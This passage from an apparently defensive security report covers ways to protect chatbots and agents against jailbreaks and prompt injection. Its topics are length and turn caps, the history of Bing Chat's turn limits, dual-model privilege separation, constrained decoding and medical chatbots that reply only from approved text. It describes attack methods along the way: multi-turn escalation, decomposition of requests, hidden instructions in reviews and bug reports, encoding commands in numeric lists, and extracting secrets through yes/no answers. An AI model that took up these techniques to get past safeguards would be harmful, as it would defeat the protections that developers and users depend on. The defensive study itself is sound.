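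Their result looks more encouraging than Anil and colleagues' attempt to train on prompts containing up to ten examples, but the two are compatible. In both, longer attacks work better once the model's training has stopped. A cap on input length could therefore complement training on short attacks by keeping attackers to lengths at which the training works.

Fu and colleagues also tested requests that another language model had reworded, without a suffix. Training on five-token suffixes reduced the success rate of these requests from 84% to 53% on Vicuna 7B and from 71% to 20% on Qwen2.5 7B. Training on longer suffixes brought little or no further improvement. These results suggest that the strength of reworded requests has little to do with length. However, one disguise based on fiction failed completely on both models after training on 20-token suffixes, so the training helped with some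 reframed requests.

### Long inputs made of harmless text

A long input can weaken a model's refusals even if it contains no harmful examples. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined each of 80 harmful requests with increasing amounts of harmless text on a related subject. A classifier judged whether the model had carried out the request.

| Model | Success rate without added text | Success rate with long added text |
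|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% |

The increase for Gemini is about five of the 80 requests, which is weak evidence by itself. Mistral refused less often as the text grew, but its answers were also less useful to an attacker. All four models are small or older, and they differ too much from each other to predict how a current flagship model would behave.

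Shah and colleagues conclude that length is a main cause of the weakness. Their other experiments complicate this, because unrelated text had much less effect than related text. The position of the request also mattered, and they suggest that developers put the user's request at the end of the prompt. A length cap would limit this attack, but changing how the application arranges its input might also limit it, without any drawback for honest users.

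Some attacks use a long input to hide the request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) studies attacks that scatter incomplete fragments of a request through a long text, so that the model has to find and combine them before it can recognise the request's purpose. The researchers varied how much the model had to reconstruct while keeping the length fixed, which separates the effect of reconstruction difficulty from that of length.

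Model makers can also strengthen refusals without shortening the input. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini use more computation to reason before answering. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, though the researchers report important exceptions.

Long inputs are a particular problem for developers who rely on a system prompt. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compared a protective system prompt with defences that adjust the model's activations at every token. With short inputs, the system prompt worked about as well as the others. As the researchers added padding, it became less effective, until the model did worse with the prompt than without it at the same amount of padding. The best of the other defences remained effective. Many application developers rent a model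 from another company and cannot adjust its activations. A cap on length also helps them by keeping the system prompt from becoming a tiny part of a very long input.

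## Bing Chat's five-turn limit and the choice of a length cap

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and users soon published its stranger replies. According to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he was unhappy in his marriage. It also insisted to another user that the year was still 2022. O'Brien reported in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that it might insult people's looks or compare them to Adolf Hitler.

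Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the chatbot's first week, linked such replies to sessions of 15 or more questions and suggested two causes. A very long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft thought most people would never see the second problem because it took a lot of prompting.

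On 17 February, Microsoft limited each session to 5 turns and each user to 50 turns a day. A turn was one question and Bing's reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the earlier conversation to avoid confusing the model.

Microsoft presented the cap as a remedy for a confused model, not as a defence against attacks. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's account of its safety measures, lists the cap under "conversational drift" and separately lists classifiers and instructions to the model as measures against misuse. Pezzone, in *Microsoft is limiting Bing AI's responses so things don't get too weird*, wrote that clearing the conversation would stop users from tricking the chatbot, but Microsoft's announcement did not claim this.

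According to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack [Updated]* (2023), a student named Kevin Liu had already used prompt injection to obtain the chatbot's system prompt the day after the launch. Microsoft's posts about the cap don't mention this attack or give any attack success rates, so the case is not evidence that a turn limit stops attacks.

### How many conversations the cap cut short

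Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure is little help in judging a five-turn cap, because it covers only conversations of at least 25 turns, or at least 50 if Bing's replies don't count as messages.

A Microsoft spokesperson gave a more useful figure to Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*: 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. About one in ten had 15 or more, which is over five turns by either way of counting. Some people in these longer conversations were testing the chatbot's limits, as the journalist Comeau (2023) admitted to doing in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*. Others were using it for entertainment, which Microsoft said it had not fully foreseen.

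Endicott's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports a backlash against the cap on social media. On 21 February, Microsoft raised it to 6 turns a session and 60 a day. Digital Trends reported a rise to 10 and 120 on 8 March, and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* describes later rises to 20 and 200, then to 30 and 300 on 1 June. The 30-turn limit allowed sessions twice as long as those in which Microsoft had first noticed problems.

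Microsoft (2024) removed both limits for business customers with a licence for its Copilot assistant. Microsoft (2026) mentions no turn limit in its partial list of protections for individual Copilot users, although Copilot may remind them to take a break.

### Four kinds of limit

Bing Chat had both a turn limit and a daily quota. Developers can also limit the length of messages or replies, and each kind of limit obstructs a different attack.

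| Limit | Attack it obstructs | How an attacker can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Characters or tokens per message | Long role-play scripts, and messages filled with examples or padding | Use a shorter disguise, or spread the text over several messages |
| Turns per session | Gradually steering a conversation towards a harmful request | Open a new session |
| Messages per user per day | Automated searches that try many versions of a request | Wait a day, or use several accounts |
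| Tokens per reply | Long harmful answers, and free work such as programs | Ask for the answer in parts |

Even a very tight limit on message length can fail. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered "prompt injection" hack* (2022) describes a bot that posted about remote jobs. Twitter users got it to repeat embarrassing phrases, although an ordinary tweet could hold only 280 characters.

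Turn limits target attacks such as Crescendo, which *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes as a series of innocuous requests that slowly escalates, so that no single message looks unsafe. Five turns may be enough for this general kind of attack. *AutoAdv* (2025) tested software that revises its approach after each reply and reports a success rate of 86% within five turns, compared with 35% for a single message.

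However, five turns also give the attacker five chances. If each had an independent 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. The chances are probably not independent, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, so the conversation itself may still have helped. *MultiBreak* (2026) counted only one attempt of each kind and also found that conversations succeeded more often than single messages. But separate software wrote the single messages, and it may have written weaker attacks.

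The reason for the increase affects which limit a developer should choose. If attackers benefit mainly from repeated attempts, a turn limit achieves little, because they can make the next attempt in a new session. A daily quota limits the number of attempts. PAIR, another automated attack, needs about 20 queries to succeed, so a quota of 50 would allow two such attacks a day.

A quota works only if the application can tell users apart. OpenAI advises developers to make people log in, and suggests that requiring a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. Each additional check makes it harder to open a second account but also puts off some honest users.

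Limits on reply length do not stop short harmful answers. A limit of 500 tokens would cut off most of the programs that people ask shop chatbots to write, but the Chevrolet chatbot agreed to sell a car for a dollar in a single sentence.

### New sessions and split requests

When an attacker opens a new session, the model no longer receives the earlier conversation, so any gradual steering is lost. But the attacker still has a copy, so he can resend the messages that worked and change only the one that failed. Under Bing's original limits, he could do this in ten full sessions a day. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn attacks, accounts for such retries by counting an attacker's queries separately from the turns, since one turn can involve several attempts.

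The limits on message length and number of turns together determine how much text an attacker can send in a session. With 1,000 characters per message and five turns, the total is 5,000 characters, so a developer should choose the two limits together.

A request is harder to block when its parts don't need to be in the same conversation. Someone who wants a program from a shop's chatbot could ask for one small piece in each session and join the pieces himself. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls this a decomposition attack, and describes a version in which every second request is harmless and unrelated to the rest. Limits on message or session length don't stop the attack, because each message can be short and each session can last one turn. A daily quota slows the attacker down, but he can continue the next day.

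To catch such an attack, a monitor has to detect that some of a user's messages are harmful in combination, even when other messages come between them. It therefore needs the user's earlier sessions, so the company has to store them and link them to an account.

### What official guides recommend

OpenAI recommends limiting users' messages to help avoid prompt injection, and says that limiting the length of replies reduces misuse. Salesforce also recommends limiting users' messages, as a defence against role play and imaginary situations.

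Neither company gives evidence for this advice or suggests how long a message should be. Salesforce does tell developers that if text fails a check, they should leave all of it out of the prompt. This is safer than cutting a message off at the limit, because people often put their question at the end, and the model would then answer a message with the question missing.

### Choosing a cap from real messages

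Without a recommended number, a developer can start from the lengths of the messages that customers send, which are usually short. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) analysed 4,000 customer service conversations and found that the median length of the user's text was 19 words and the median conversation had three user turns. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) found that prompts to general assistants had a median length of 13 tokens.

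However, a median doesn't show how many people a cap affects. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that one collection of Gemini conversations had a median of three exchanges but a mean of 11.2, because a few conversations were very long. The developer needs the whole distribution, especially the longest message each customer sent, since one message over the limit is enough to turn a customer away.

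The following figures are invented. They show the longest message from each of 10,000 legitimate customers of a furniture shop's chatbot over a month.

| Longest message (characters) | Customers | Customers with a longer message |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 6,200 | 3,800 |
| 101–250 | 2,500 | 1,300 |
| 251–500 | 800 | 500 |
| 501–1,000 | 300 | 200 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 120 | 80 |
| Over 2,000 | 80 | 0 |

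A cap of 500 characters would reject at least one request from 500 customers (5%), compared with 80 customers (0.8%) for a cap of 2,000. The developer has to decide whether the tighter cap's extra protection justifies affecting 420 more customers.

Caps of 500 and 2,000 characters would both let through a past-tense question or a short poem. The 500-character cap would exclude a 1,500-character role-play script and leave less room for examples. At about four characters per token, a common rule of thumb for English, 500 characters would hold four examples of 30 tokens each, and 2,000 would hold 16. The power law for attacks that use such examples suggests that this difference matters, but how much depends on the model.

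The developer can test this by writing attacks that fit each cap and running them against the chatbot. If the attacks succeed about as often at 500 characters as at 2,000, the tighter cap turns away 420 customers with little security benefit. For a shop whose chatbot can only give out public information, even a large drop in successful attacks might not justify the tighter cap.

The messages used to choose a length cap should come from real customers. *Screen Before You Serve* also had language models play the customers, and their median text was 111 words long, almost six times as long as the real customers' text. A developer who relied on simulated customers could easily set a much looser cap than necessary. The developer might also set the turn limit too low, because the simulated conversations stopped at eight turns, while the 95th percentile for real ones was ten.

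An existing limit can distort the data as well. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) studied conversations on Chai, an app for talking to chatbots, and found an unusual number that were exactly 70 messages long. People who didn't pay could send at most 70 messages a day, and some used them all in one conversation. The data can't show how long they would have continued without the limit.

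### Who loses most from a cap

A length cap that rejects few messages overall can still reject a much higher share from some people, especially those who paste in documents. *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) found conversations that used the model's full limit of 8,192 tokens from the first message, possibly because people wanted a summary or an analysis of code. At the furniture shop, the 80 customers with the longest messages might include people who pasted in a chain of emails about a damaged delivery. They may need help more than someone asking about opening hours, and they can't easily shorten the emails without losing details of the complaint.

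A cap measured in tokens also disadvantages speakers of some languages, because their text takes more tokens to convey the same information. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) found that Telugu and Georgian needed up to five times as many. Newer models may have smaller gaps, but better training data may not close them completely. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) found large differences even between tokenizers trained separately for each language with the same amount of text and the same vocabulary size.

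In the invented example, a cap of 500 tokens would allow about 2,000 characters of English and turn away 0.8% of English-speaking customers. For a language that needs five times as many tokens, the same cap would allow only the equivalent of 400 characters of English. If customers writing in that language had as much to say, the cap would turn away between 5% and 13% of them.

Raising the cap to 2,500 tokens for everyone would solve this, but it would also give an attacker who writes in English five times as much room. A cap in characters avoids the differences in token counts, although languages also differ in how many characters they need. The developer can find the affected languages by counting rejected customers in each language, and can raise the limit for those languages. An attacker could switch to one of them, but the extra tokens would hold no more content than the English limit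 allows.

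## Three agents that pass on only numbers and fixed choices

A length cap limits how much an attacker can write, but the model can still act on whatever fits. Developers can instead divide the work between two models. The first reads untrusted text but cannot act on it, and passes only numbers and fixed choices to the second, which can act. Jacob and colleagues call this type-directed privilege separation. They used it to build three agents (applications in which a language model uses tools such as a web browser or an email account) and compared each with an undefended version.

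### One model that reads and one that acts

The idea of using two models comes from an earlier design. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an assistant with a privileged model, a quarantined model and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model receives the user's requests and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as emails from strangers, and has no tools. If the user asks for a summary of her latest email, the assistant works as follows:

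1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email.
2. The controller stores the email under a name, such as VAR1, and tells the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

VAR1 and VAR2 are opaque variables, which the privileged model can use but cannot read. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it cannot make the privileged model delete the user's emails, because that model never receives the instruction.

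*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this design mathematically and finds that an injection cannot add an action to the privileged model's plan. But in one of the paper's examples, an injection makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the assistant then sends. A developer should therefore keep private information away from the quarantined model if an outsider will see its output.

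Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

The design also rules out tasks that require the privileged model to know something about the untrusted text. To fix a software bug, for example, an agent needs to know something about the bug report. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested a bug-fixing agent whose quarantined model could send nothing to the privileged one. The agent fixed none of 232 bugs, while an undefended agent fixed 61.2%.

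Willison's one exception let the quarantined model sort text into fixed categories and pass on the result, provided that software first checked that the answer was one of them. Jacob and colleagues extend this exception to four types of data: integers, decimals, true/false values and enumerated values. The quarantined model can combine several of these in one reply and can still store free text in opaque variables.

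*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) developed a similar idea at about the same time. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, from true/false values up to free text. In one example, an assistant has to add a meeting to the calendar if any of three emails contains a request for one. The privileged model is told only whether there is such a request. The quarantined model then extracts the details into an opaque variable, which goes into the calendar without the privileged model reading it.

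### Enforcing the format token by token

A model told to answer with a number may not do so, especially if the text it reads contains conflicting instructions. As with the restricted grammar for database queries, software can enforce the format by checking the finished reply or by excluding invalid tokens as the model writes. Costa and colleagues use the second method, called constrained decoding.

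At each step, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. With constrained decoding, software first works out which tokens could continue a valid reply. It changes the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes the token's probability zero. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the resulting probability of a permitted token v as

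q(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w))

Here ℓ(v) is the model's score for v, and the sum covers every permitted token w. The formula scales up the probabilities of the permitted tokens so that they add to 100%, keeping their proportions the same.

Suppose a model has to rate a product review from 0 to 10, but an instruction hidden in the review has made the model likely to start writing a sentence instead. The probabilities in this table are invented.

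| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy" | 70% | 0% |
| "2" | 12% | 60% |
| "8" | 6% | 30% |
| Other digits | 2% | 10% |
| All other tokens | 10% | 0% |

If the model writes "1", the software has to let it either add a "0" or end the number. For longer formats, the software converts the rules into a finite-state machine, a map of every position in a valid reply and the tokens that can come next. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the software can prepare the permitted tokens for each position in advance, so looking them up takes almost no time. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives an example from JSON, a common format for exchanging data, in which only a quotation mark or a closing bracket can follow the curly bracket that opens a record.

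*Attention Meets Reachability* proves that every finished reply obeys the format. But as *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out, constrained decoding does not guarantee that the model will finish or that its answer will be right, so the application should still reject incomplete replies. In the example, the software prevents the hidden instruction from passing on a sentence, but the instruction may be why the model chooses a 2 over an 8.

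### Shopping with scores in place of reviews

Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent receives a request for a product with certain features and a maximum price. It searches a test website with about 1.2 million products, opens the pages of likely matches and buys one. The website had no reviews, so the researchers used GPT-4o to write some. To attack the agent, they added a false warning to one review of the product the user wanted, claiming that the product was illegal and that the agent had to leave the page.

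In the defended version, a quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10, rating how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median of each score, the number of reviews and the rest of the product page.

The median limits the influence of a single review. Suppose five reviews have support scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. If an attacker changes one of the nines to 0, the median stays at 8, while the mean falls from 8.2 to 6.4. This works only while most reviews are genuine, and it doesn't protect a product with one or two reviews, so the agent also needs the number of reviews.

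The researchers ran 500 requests five times each and counted a request as successful if the agent earned full marks at least three times. The undefended agent succeeded on 21.8% and the defended one on 22.4%, a difference of three requests. Both figures are low because the test is hard, and a specialised agent that other researchers had trained for this website reached 28.7%. The defence cut the attack success rate from 31.7% to zero.

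However, this test was very unlikely to reveal a loss of utility, because the agent was scored on finding a product with the right features and price, both of which it could read on the product page. Shoppers also use reviews to avoid badly made products, and the results don't show whether two median scores are enough for that.

The design also treats the rest of the page as safe, so it would not stop a dishonest seller from putting instructions in the product description.

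### Arranging meetings from a list of time slots

The calendar agent arranges a meeting by exchanging emails with the other person. The researchers put 200 imaginary people into 100 pairs and generated a week of appointments for each person. A second agent played the person receiving the invitation. In the attack, it claimed to be trustworthy and asked for all the event descriptions in the user's calendar. The undefended agent, which read the emails and the calendar together, disclosed private information in 63% of the exchanges.

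In the defended version, the quarantined model reads the emails but has no access to the calendar. It returns a list of times the other person suggested, choosing each from the week's 63 one-hour slots between 8 am and 5 pm. It also writes a description of the meeting, which the application stores as an opaque variable.

The privileged model compares the suggested times with the calendar. It then either proposes other times or ends the exchange and adds the meeting to the calendar. A separate model writes the emails from the times the privileged model proposes and receives no text from the quarantined model.

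The defended agent found a suitable time in 91% of exchanges and the undefended one in 90%, a difference of one exchange. The attack success rate fell to zero with the defence.

The attack success rate counts only leaks of the marker phrase in the event descriptions. The defence cannot keep the rest of the calendar completely private, because the agent has to reveal some free times to arrange a meeting. A persistent attacker could suggest one slot after another and work out from the replies when the user is busy, without learning why.

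The opaque variable also needs care after the meeting is in the calendar, because its text came from an untrusted email and the privileged model can read the calendar. If the agent later uses the same calendar to arrange another meeting, it could read an instruction that an attacker hid in the first meeting's description. The application would have to remember which descriptions came from outside and keep hiding them from the privileged model.

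### Fixing bugs without reading the report

The bug-fixing agent receives a bug report, examines the program's files and edits them to fix the bug. Many public projects accept reports from anyone, including attackers. Jacob and colleagues tested the agent with GPT-5.2 on 180 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of programming problems. Their attack added an instruction to the end of each report telling the agent to create an unrelated file.

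The defended version is much more complicated than the other two:

1. A quarantined agent reads the report, investigates a copy of the program and fills in a form. It selects one of about 50 categories of bug and one of three levels of difficulty. It then lists suspicious parts of the program by file number and line numbers, and chooses a role for each, such as the likely source of the bug.
2. A planner, which sees the form but not the report, examines a clean copy of the program and writes three possible plans for the repair.
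3. A judge, which can read the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. A privileged agent receives the form and the chosen plan and repairs another clean copy.

The plans are ordinary text, but they are safe to pass on because the planner has not read anything the attacker wrote. The judge has read the attacker's text, so the application lets it return only a number.

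The table shows the results for all three agents, with the undefended figure first.

| Agent | What the quarantined model passes on | Utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two scores for each review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar | A list of time slots | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | Categories, file numbers and line numbers | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

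Bug fixing is the only task on which the defence reduced utility. The defended agent fixed 81 of the 180 bugs, about a third fewer than the 123 that the undefended agent fixed.

Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the explanations in bug reports. A time slot contains everything the calendar agent needs to know about a suggested time, but a bug report often describes what the program should do, what it does instead and how to reproduce the problem. Suppose a user reports that a program rounds 2.5 down to 2, when the user expected 3. The form can record a calculation error in lines 80 to 95 of a certain file, but it has no field for the answer the user expected. The privileged agent may find that the code rounds consistently and see nothing to repair.

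The researchers argue that 45% is still substantial, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, fixed 48% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite without a defence. They expect the defended agent to improve as models do. That may be true, but a better model could recover information that the form leaves out only by working it out from the program.

### How much a restricted reply can carry

Jacob and colleagues argue that a number cannot express a command. This is less certain for a very large number or a long list of small ones, because either can encode text.

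A value that the model chooses from N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits. Two whole-number scores from 0 to 10 have 11 × 11 = 121 combinations, so together they carry at most about 7 bits. A choice among 63 time slots carries at most about 6 bits.

| Reply | Maximum information |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit |
| One of 63 time slots | 6.0 bits |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 6.9 bits |
| A list of 10 time slots | 60 bits |
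| A list of 100 time slots | 598 bits |
| 100 characters of free text | 657 bits |

The last row assumes the 95 characters on an English keyboard, including the space. *Decode-Time Grammars* measures freedom similarly, by summing the logarithm of the number of permitted tokens at each step. Text that the format fixes in advance, such as a field name, adds nothing to the total.

Seven bits are too few to encode a sentence and, by Fort's measurements of attack resistance, too few to control even one token of another model's output. But a longer list can carry more information. Two scores have 121 possible combinations, more than the 95 characters on a keyboard, so a quarantined model under an attacker's control could use each pair of scores to represent one character. A list of 100 pairs could then spell out a 100-character instruction, even though every number in it would be valid.

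The privileged model would have to recognise the code and follow the message, which may be unlikely. None of the attacks in the three tests tried such a code. But Wei and colleagues' results with Base64 show that some models can read and answer encoded requests, so a developer should not assume the model will fail to read the code.

Limiting lists to a short maximum length removes most of the risk. Three time slots carry 18 bits, or about 15 if the application removes duplicates and puts the slots in order. In the calendar and bug-fixing designs, the quarantined model determines the length of the list, so the developer should set a limit and, for the same reason, restrict integers to a range. The shopping agent can avoid long lists if ordinary software calculates the medians, because the privileged model then receives two scores and a count, however many reviews there are.

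### Passing on a short hint

Hu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the three agents, tried to recover the lost utility by allowing a small amount of free text. One model reads the bug report and monitors the privileged model's progress. At each step, it can send the privileged model a hint of up to 100 characters about what to do next, so it does not have to summarise the entire report in advance.

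With GPT-5.2, this agent fixed 62.5% of the 232 bugs, slightly more than the undefended agent's 61.2%. A fixed set of attacks never succeeded against it, but succeeded 97.0% of the time against the undefended agent. The hints cannot guarantee safety, however, because an instruction can fit in 100 characters. Hu and colleagues rely on recent models being hard to attack with short text, and have another model check each hint for instructions.

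The researchers then attacked the design with knowledge of how it worked. They used an automated search to find persuasive hints, and instructed the model that read the report to copy them. The model always copied them in separate tests of this step. At least one malicious hint passed the check in 57 of the 232 cases, and the privileged model carried out the attacker's instruction in 11 of them, or 4.7% of the total. None of the attacks succeeded when the researchers ran those 11 cases another five times each, so an attack's success seems to depend partly on chance, and an attacker who can submit many reports could keep trying.

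In a smaller test, raising the limit on hints from 50 to 200 characters helped the agent fix more bugs but also helped the attacks succeed. In a different test, an assistant that used the workplace messaging service Slack completed 90.5% of its tasks without the defence but only 66.7% with hints of up to 200 characters.

The form loses a large share of the repairs, but it leaves no room for a written instruction as long as its lists are short. The hints preserve nearly all the repairs but carry a small and uncertain risk. The form is the better choice if a malicious change to the program would be very harmful.

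### False values and other limits

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still make the quarantined model send a false value, but they consider this a different problem from prompt injection.

The harm from a false value depends on what the privileged model does with it. An attacker targeting a shopper gains little by forcing a review's score down to zero, since he could have written a bad review instead. The bug-fixing agent could do more harm, because a misleading report could make the quarantined agent identify a correct password check as the source of a bug, and the privileged agent might then weaken the check. The attack success rate of zero doesn't measure this risk, because the researchers checked only whether the agent had created the unrelated file.

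The number of bits an attacker controls does not indicate how serious this kind of harm can be. If the recruiter's tool from the start of the report used a quarantined model that answered only yes or no, a hidden line in a CV would control just one bit, but that bit would decide whether the candidate got an interview. A developer should use a restricted reply for such a decision only if a wrong answer is tolerable or something else can check it.

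Designing the format also takes work. Jacob and colleagues set aside 52 bugs for development and needed considerable testing to settle on a format, and a developer with a different task would have to start again. Every defended agent needs at least two models, or two separate uses of the same one, which adds cost and delay. Fixed formats can also make the quarantined model's answers less accurate.

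The broader approach of enforcing security outside the model has had little testing against adaptive attackers. In a small preliminary test, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) found that one such defence withstood an adaptive attack but considerably reduced utility.

### When the user is the attacker

All three agents are designed for trusted users, so the results don't directly apply to a customer who attacks a shop's chatbot. Willison's design also depends on trusting the user, and he warns that it fails if someone tricks the user into pasting in untrusted text.

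A developer can adapt the design by treating the customer's message as the untrusted text. At the furniture shop, a quarantined model could read the message and return one of several request types and a product number from the catalogue.

This version closely resembles the approved-request list and the query template, and it has the same difficulty with unforeseen requests. It may not need a privileged model, because ordinary software can look up a price once it has the product number.

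The original agents lose some of their protection when the user is the attacker. The median of many reviews is reliable because different people wrote them, but a customer writes every word of his own message. He may also want the model to return a particular value. If the quarantined model decides whether a sofa arrived damaged, and a yes leads to a refund, he only has to lie to get one. The shop needs evidence that he does not control, such as the courier's record or an inspection of the returned sofa.

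Restricted values can also reveal secrets to a user who asks enough questions. An assistant that answers only yes or no about a six-digit code discloses at most one bit per answer, but 20 answers can distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities (just over a million), enough to identify the code. Restricting the format of the answers only slows the attacker down, so the developer has to prevent the assistant from using the code in them.

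The reply to the user needs its own restriction. If the model that reads a customer's message also writes the answer, the customer can still ask it for an insulting poem or a forbidden explanation, however strictly the application limits what that model passes to other models. OpenAI recommends fixed formats between the steps of an agent because they remove the free text in which an attacker could insert instructions, but warns that they "don't fully remove" the risk. It separately advises developers to check users' messages for jailbreaks.

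## Medical chatbots that reply only from approved material

Jacob and colleagues built their agents for honest users and restricted what one model could send to another. A medical chatbot may also need protection from its own users, in which case the developer has to control the replies those users read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider two such chatbots, one that answers questions about medicines from their official leaflets and one that passes a patient's symptoms to a database or a doctor. They assess the safety of several designs for each by reasoning alone and report no tests.

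### When a wrong answer may be illegal

The EU's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires medicines to come with a leaflet, unless the packaging carries all the necessary information, and sets the order of the leaflet's contents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that leaflets contain no hidden instructions because the law controls them closely. The danger comes from the user, who might get the chatbot to say something the company legally cannot.

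The rules for medical chatbots depend on the country. In the researchers' examples, the chatbot must not discuss competitors or use trade names, may use only information from the leaflet, and must not give incorrect answers. If the leaflet mentions a slight chance of nausea, the chatbot must not tell a user that she won't feel sick.

Such an answer could break EU advertising law, which forbids medicine adverts to the public that offer a diagnosis, or suggest that a medicine has no side effects or is at least as good as another treatment. The law defines advertising as material meant to promote a medicine's prescription, supply, sale or use, so it is more likely to cover a manufacturer's chatbot than a hospital's. The details may soon change, since new laws are expected to enter into force in 2026, followed by a two-year transition, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

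### One question, three kinds of reply

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a user with a headache who takes sertraline, an antidepressant, and asks whether he can take paracetamol. Suppose the sertraline leaflet lists headache as a side effect and warns about some painkillers, such as ibuprofen, but doesn't mention paracetamol.

In the first design, the model writes an answer and cites the parts of the leaflet that support it. If a user asks whether paracetamol is safe, the model might answer yes and cite the warning about painkillers, because the warning doesn't mention paracetamol. The citation is real, but the leaflet doesn't say that paracetamol is safe. The researchers say that even advising the user to ask a doctor could be a problem, because that is medical advice from outside the leaflet. Users can check the citations, but many won't, and a determined user can still persuade the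 model to give an illegal answer.

In the second design, the model only finds the relevant passages, and the application displays them. The user would see the warning about certain painkillers and the line about headaches, and would have to draw his own conclusion. Software should copy the passages, because a model that retyped them could change a word. The developer can number the passages and have the model return only the numbers. This resembles a list of approved requests, except that the developer has approved the answers.

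The third design produces answers that are easier to read. A model summarises the chosen passages without seeing the user's question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this context minimisation, meaning that the application removes text from the model's input once the model no longer needs it. The user's message still affects which passages the model summarises, but the user cannot tell the model what to write about them.

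However, a summary can change the meaning. If the model shortened "certain painkillers" to "painkillers", the user might think the leaflet warned against paracetamol. The developers of an asthma chatbot had a similar concern when they experimented with ChatGPT in 2023. *A text-based conversational agent for asthma support* explains that experts had worded the standard advice on asthma attacks with extreme care, and that the developers were unwilling to send users generated answers that no expert had reviewed.

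Because the summaries in this design don't depend on the question, the developer can produce them in advance and have a pharmacist check them. This works only if the model summarises each passage separately. A leaflet with 40 passages then needs 40 summaries, whereas a separate summary for every combination of passages would require more than a trillion (2⁴⁰).

### Genuine passages that leave out a warning

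Showing only leaflet passages prevents the chatbot from inventing anything, but the reply can still be unsafe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a user could get the model to skip relevant passages, such as the contraindications. The chatbot might then show the correct dose without the warning that people with liver disease must not take the medicine.

A user who deliberately words a prompt so that the chatbot selects misleading approved material mostly misleads himself, although he could publish a screenshot or trick someone else into pasting in his prompt. Accidental omissions are probably a bigger problem. For example, a woman who asks about a drug's dose may not mention that she is pregnant, which makes the model less likely to select the warning about pregnancy.

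Models also miss relevant text when nobody is attacking them. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about research papers by returning passages from them. A small specialised model returned 45% of the words that annotators marked as relevant. A much larger general model returned 63%, but 70% of the text it returned was irrelevant, compared with 35% for the small one. Models may do better on leaflets, which are shorter and more orderly than research papers, but developers will probably still have to choose between leaving out some warnings and showing too much irrelevant text.

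A larger model doesn't always perform better. In *UTSA-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Shields-Menard, Reimers and colleagues (2025) had models select sentences from health records to answer doctors' questions. A model with 8 billion parameters selected them better than one with 70 billion.

Free-text answers can be incomplete too. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found that answers from Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were highly accurate but only moderately complete. But a chatbot that shows official text may mislead people more easily, because they have good reason to trust each sentence.

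The developer can have the application always show the contraindications, so that the most important warnings don't depend on the model. The application could also open the complete leaflet and highlight the passages the model chose. Users would then have the full text, although some will read only the highlights.

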